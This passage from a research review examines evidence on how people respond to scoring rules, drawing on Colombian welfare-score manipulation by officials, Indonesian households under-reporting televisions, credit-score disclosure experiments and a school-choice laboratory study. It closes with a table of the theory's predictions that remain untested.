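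The researchers roughly estimate that officials or others changed the scores of three million people, which cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. The jump was larger in municipalities with closer mayoral elections, where an extra vote was worth more to the politicians in charge.

The study has no comparison group of municipalities that didn't receive the formula. But applying the same formula to national household surveys, in which people had no reason to lie, produces no sharp drop at the cut-off of 47. The formula's arithmetic doesn't create one either. A recession or a change in which neighbourhoods officials visited might have lowered scores in general, but wouldn't explain a sharp drop exactly at the cut-off. Camacho and Conover don't rule out cheating by families, and mention stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children.

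As in New York's high school exams, the people who recorded the scores were responsible for most of the pile-up. A teacher or official can move a score just past a cut-off, whereas an applicant can only change some features, without being sure that will be enough. The standard model doesn't include these insiders. A lender concerned about leaks should probably worry more about staff who can edit records than about borrowers who read the formula.

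Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003. Secrecy may have made it harder for officials to aim for the cut-off, but Camacho and Conover cite research that found individuals manipulated the new system too.

### Hiding a television

A large experiment in Indonesia tested whether households respond to a hint about which possessions count when the government decides who should receive help. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, in *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, worked with the government during a census of 25 million households used to make that decision. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards.

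In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported owning 16% fewer televisions, according to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. The effect then faded, and actual television sales didn't change. Neither did the number of SIM cards that people reported or actually owned.

Misreporting is an easy way to game the criteria. Denying that you own a television takes almost no effort, while going without one is a sacrifice, so the models would also predict that people change their answers before they change what they buy. The under-reporting appeared in a separate survey, so it doesn't directly measure how many people hid a television from the census. Still, the result should somewhat reassure governments that fear publishing the criteria will distort what poor families buy.

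The Indonesian and Colombian results are compatible. An Indonesian family could learn from a new question that televisions matter, but not how much, and could change only its own answers. The Colombian officials knew every weight and the cut-off, and could change thousands of records.

### Showing borrowers their scores

The clearest sign of improvement comes from credit. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran an experiment with over 400,000 student loan borrowers. The treatment group received quarterly emails telling them that they could see their FICO score on the website of the lender, Sallie Mae. They made fewer late payments, and their scores rose.

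Quartz reports a small average rise of 0.7 points, though many borrowers never opened the emails. The rise was 1.4 points for those who opened one and 8.2 for those who also looked at their score. Borrowers chose whether to look, so the rise might be smaller if a lender showed everyone their score.

Lenders want borrowers to pay on time, so this looks more like improvement than gaming. But the emails told people where they stood, without revealing anything new about how FICO calculates the score. Homonoff and colleagues found that borrowers in the treatment group were less likely to overestimate their scores. In the models, applicants usually know their own starting point exactly and are unsure only of the rule. In reality, someone who wrongly thinks they have already passed may do nothing even if they know the rule.

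It is also unclear how much the information itself mattered, because the emails may have worked partly as reminders to pay. According to the AEA RCT Registry, some emails also explained how lenders use the score, and others said that many of the borrower's peers were working on their credit. Quartz reports that these versions did no better than the basic one.

A smaller experiment in Boston gave mixed results. *Nudging Credit Scores in the Field* studied low- to moderate-income taxpayers who had signed up for credit advice in 2013 and 2014. A random group received monthly texts with their credit score range, their financial goal and reminders to pay bills. Those who started with mid-range scores paid their bills more reliably, but their scores didn't rise, perhaps because scores are slow to reflect better habits. Those who started with high scores ended up with lower ones, because more of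 their debts went to collection.

People may have relaxed when they learned that their score was already good. This would fit the models in which applicants do nothing once they are past the cut-off, although those applicants don't let their features get worse. The texts combined several messages, so the experiment can't show which one caused the decline.

### Knowing your chance of admission

Applicants to schools and universities may be unsure of both the admission rule and their own place in the queue. This uncertainty affects how much effort they put into finding out which school suits them. Artemov and Pan studied this decision in a laboratory in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026).

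Each game has three students and two schools. School A has one place, worth 30 Australian dollars to whoever gets it. School B has room for everyone and is worth either 40 or 10 dollars to each student, with equal probability. A student can pay to find out which it is before choosing.

Suppose a student who wants to attend school A has a probability p of getting in. Without knowing what B is worth, they choose A and expect 30p + 25(1 − p), or 25 + 5p. If they know, they take B when it is worth 40, and when it is worth 10 they try for A and expect 30p + 10(1 − p). These two cases average 25 + 10p. The information is therefore worth 5p dollars (an additional calculation), which rises from nothing for students with no chance of getting into A to $5 for those sure of a place.

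When one student discovers that B suits them better, the place at A becomes free for someone else. Students have no reason to consider this benefit to others, so too few pay for the information. In theory, telling students less about their priority can help. Suppose the information costs 3 dollars and students know their exact rank. The first in line will pay for it. The second won't, because even if the first student pays, the chance that A becomes free is only one half, so the information is worth only 2.50 dollars to the second student.

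Now suppose the school tells two students only that they are the top two. If each expects the other to pay, each has a 75% chance of getting A, and the information is worth 3.75 dollars to each. Both then pay, and the three students' combined payoff after costs rises from 84.50 to 85.25 dollars (additional calculations). If each instead expects the other not to pay, the information is worth only 2.50 dollars to each, and neither pays.

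In the laboratory, participants did best overall when they knew their exact priority, worse with partial information and worst with none. Partial disclosure therefore lacked the advantage it had in theory. Participants with less information had more trouble working out how other people's decisions affected their own chances, and made more mistakes. Even when the researchers told participants their chances, some made poor decisions about whether to pay.

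The hidden information here is a student's own priority, which students cannot change, so the experiment does not test gaming or improvement. It does provide evidence of misdirected effort. It also raises doubts about the partial releases that Cohen and colleagues study, because applicants in their model must weigh the probability of each possible cut-off against the effort of reaching it. If people struggle with a game of three students and two schools, many probably won't respond to a partial release as the model predicts.

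Published chances can be hard to use outside the laboratory too. New York City classifies each applicant's chance at a high school programme as high, medium or low, and some families have found the categories confusing. In India, where applicants know their exam results but not this year's cut-offs, businesses offer "college predictors" that combine past cut-offs with the number of places available. Their users guess the current rule from old ones, as applicants do in Shao, Xie and Yang's model.

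### Predictions without a direct test

These studies support some of the theory's basic assumptions, namely that people respond to incentives, make the easier changes first and often move in the wrong direction when they can't see the rule. This evidence doesn't cover several of the theory's more surprising predictions.

| Prediction | Nearest evidence | Why it isn't a test |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly low guesses at a strict, hidden pass mark lead to many wrong refusals | Kenya experiment | Payments rose gradually with the score |
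| A hidden rule can make a group less qualified | Kenya experiment | Participants couldn't change the characteristics the rules predicted |
| Groups learn different parts of a rule from their own friends | None of these studies | None of them varied what people could learn from friends |
| Noisy information about a rule can close a gap between groups | Differences in ability in Kenya | People saw either the whole rule or none of it |
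| Announcing a set of possible rules can improve accuracy | Artemov and Pan's partial disclosure | It concerned students' priorities, not the rule |

A modified version of the Kenya experiment could test the first prediction. The app could pay a fixed prize to every participant whose score passed a threshold, but show the threshold to only half of the participants. Predictions about true quality are harder to test, because researchers would have to track an outcome that people can really change, such as repayment or exam performance, for months or years.

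SCHUFA's new score, which people in Germany can calculate themselves, may provide evidence of this kind. Researchers could check whether people changed the features it uses after its release in March 2026, and whether those who did became more likely to repay. But SCHUFA simplified its criteria at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison would combine the effect of publishing the rule with the effect of changing it. Borrowers who improve their public score also may not know whether a lender will use that score or one of the bureau's hidden ones.
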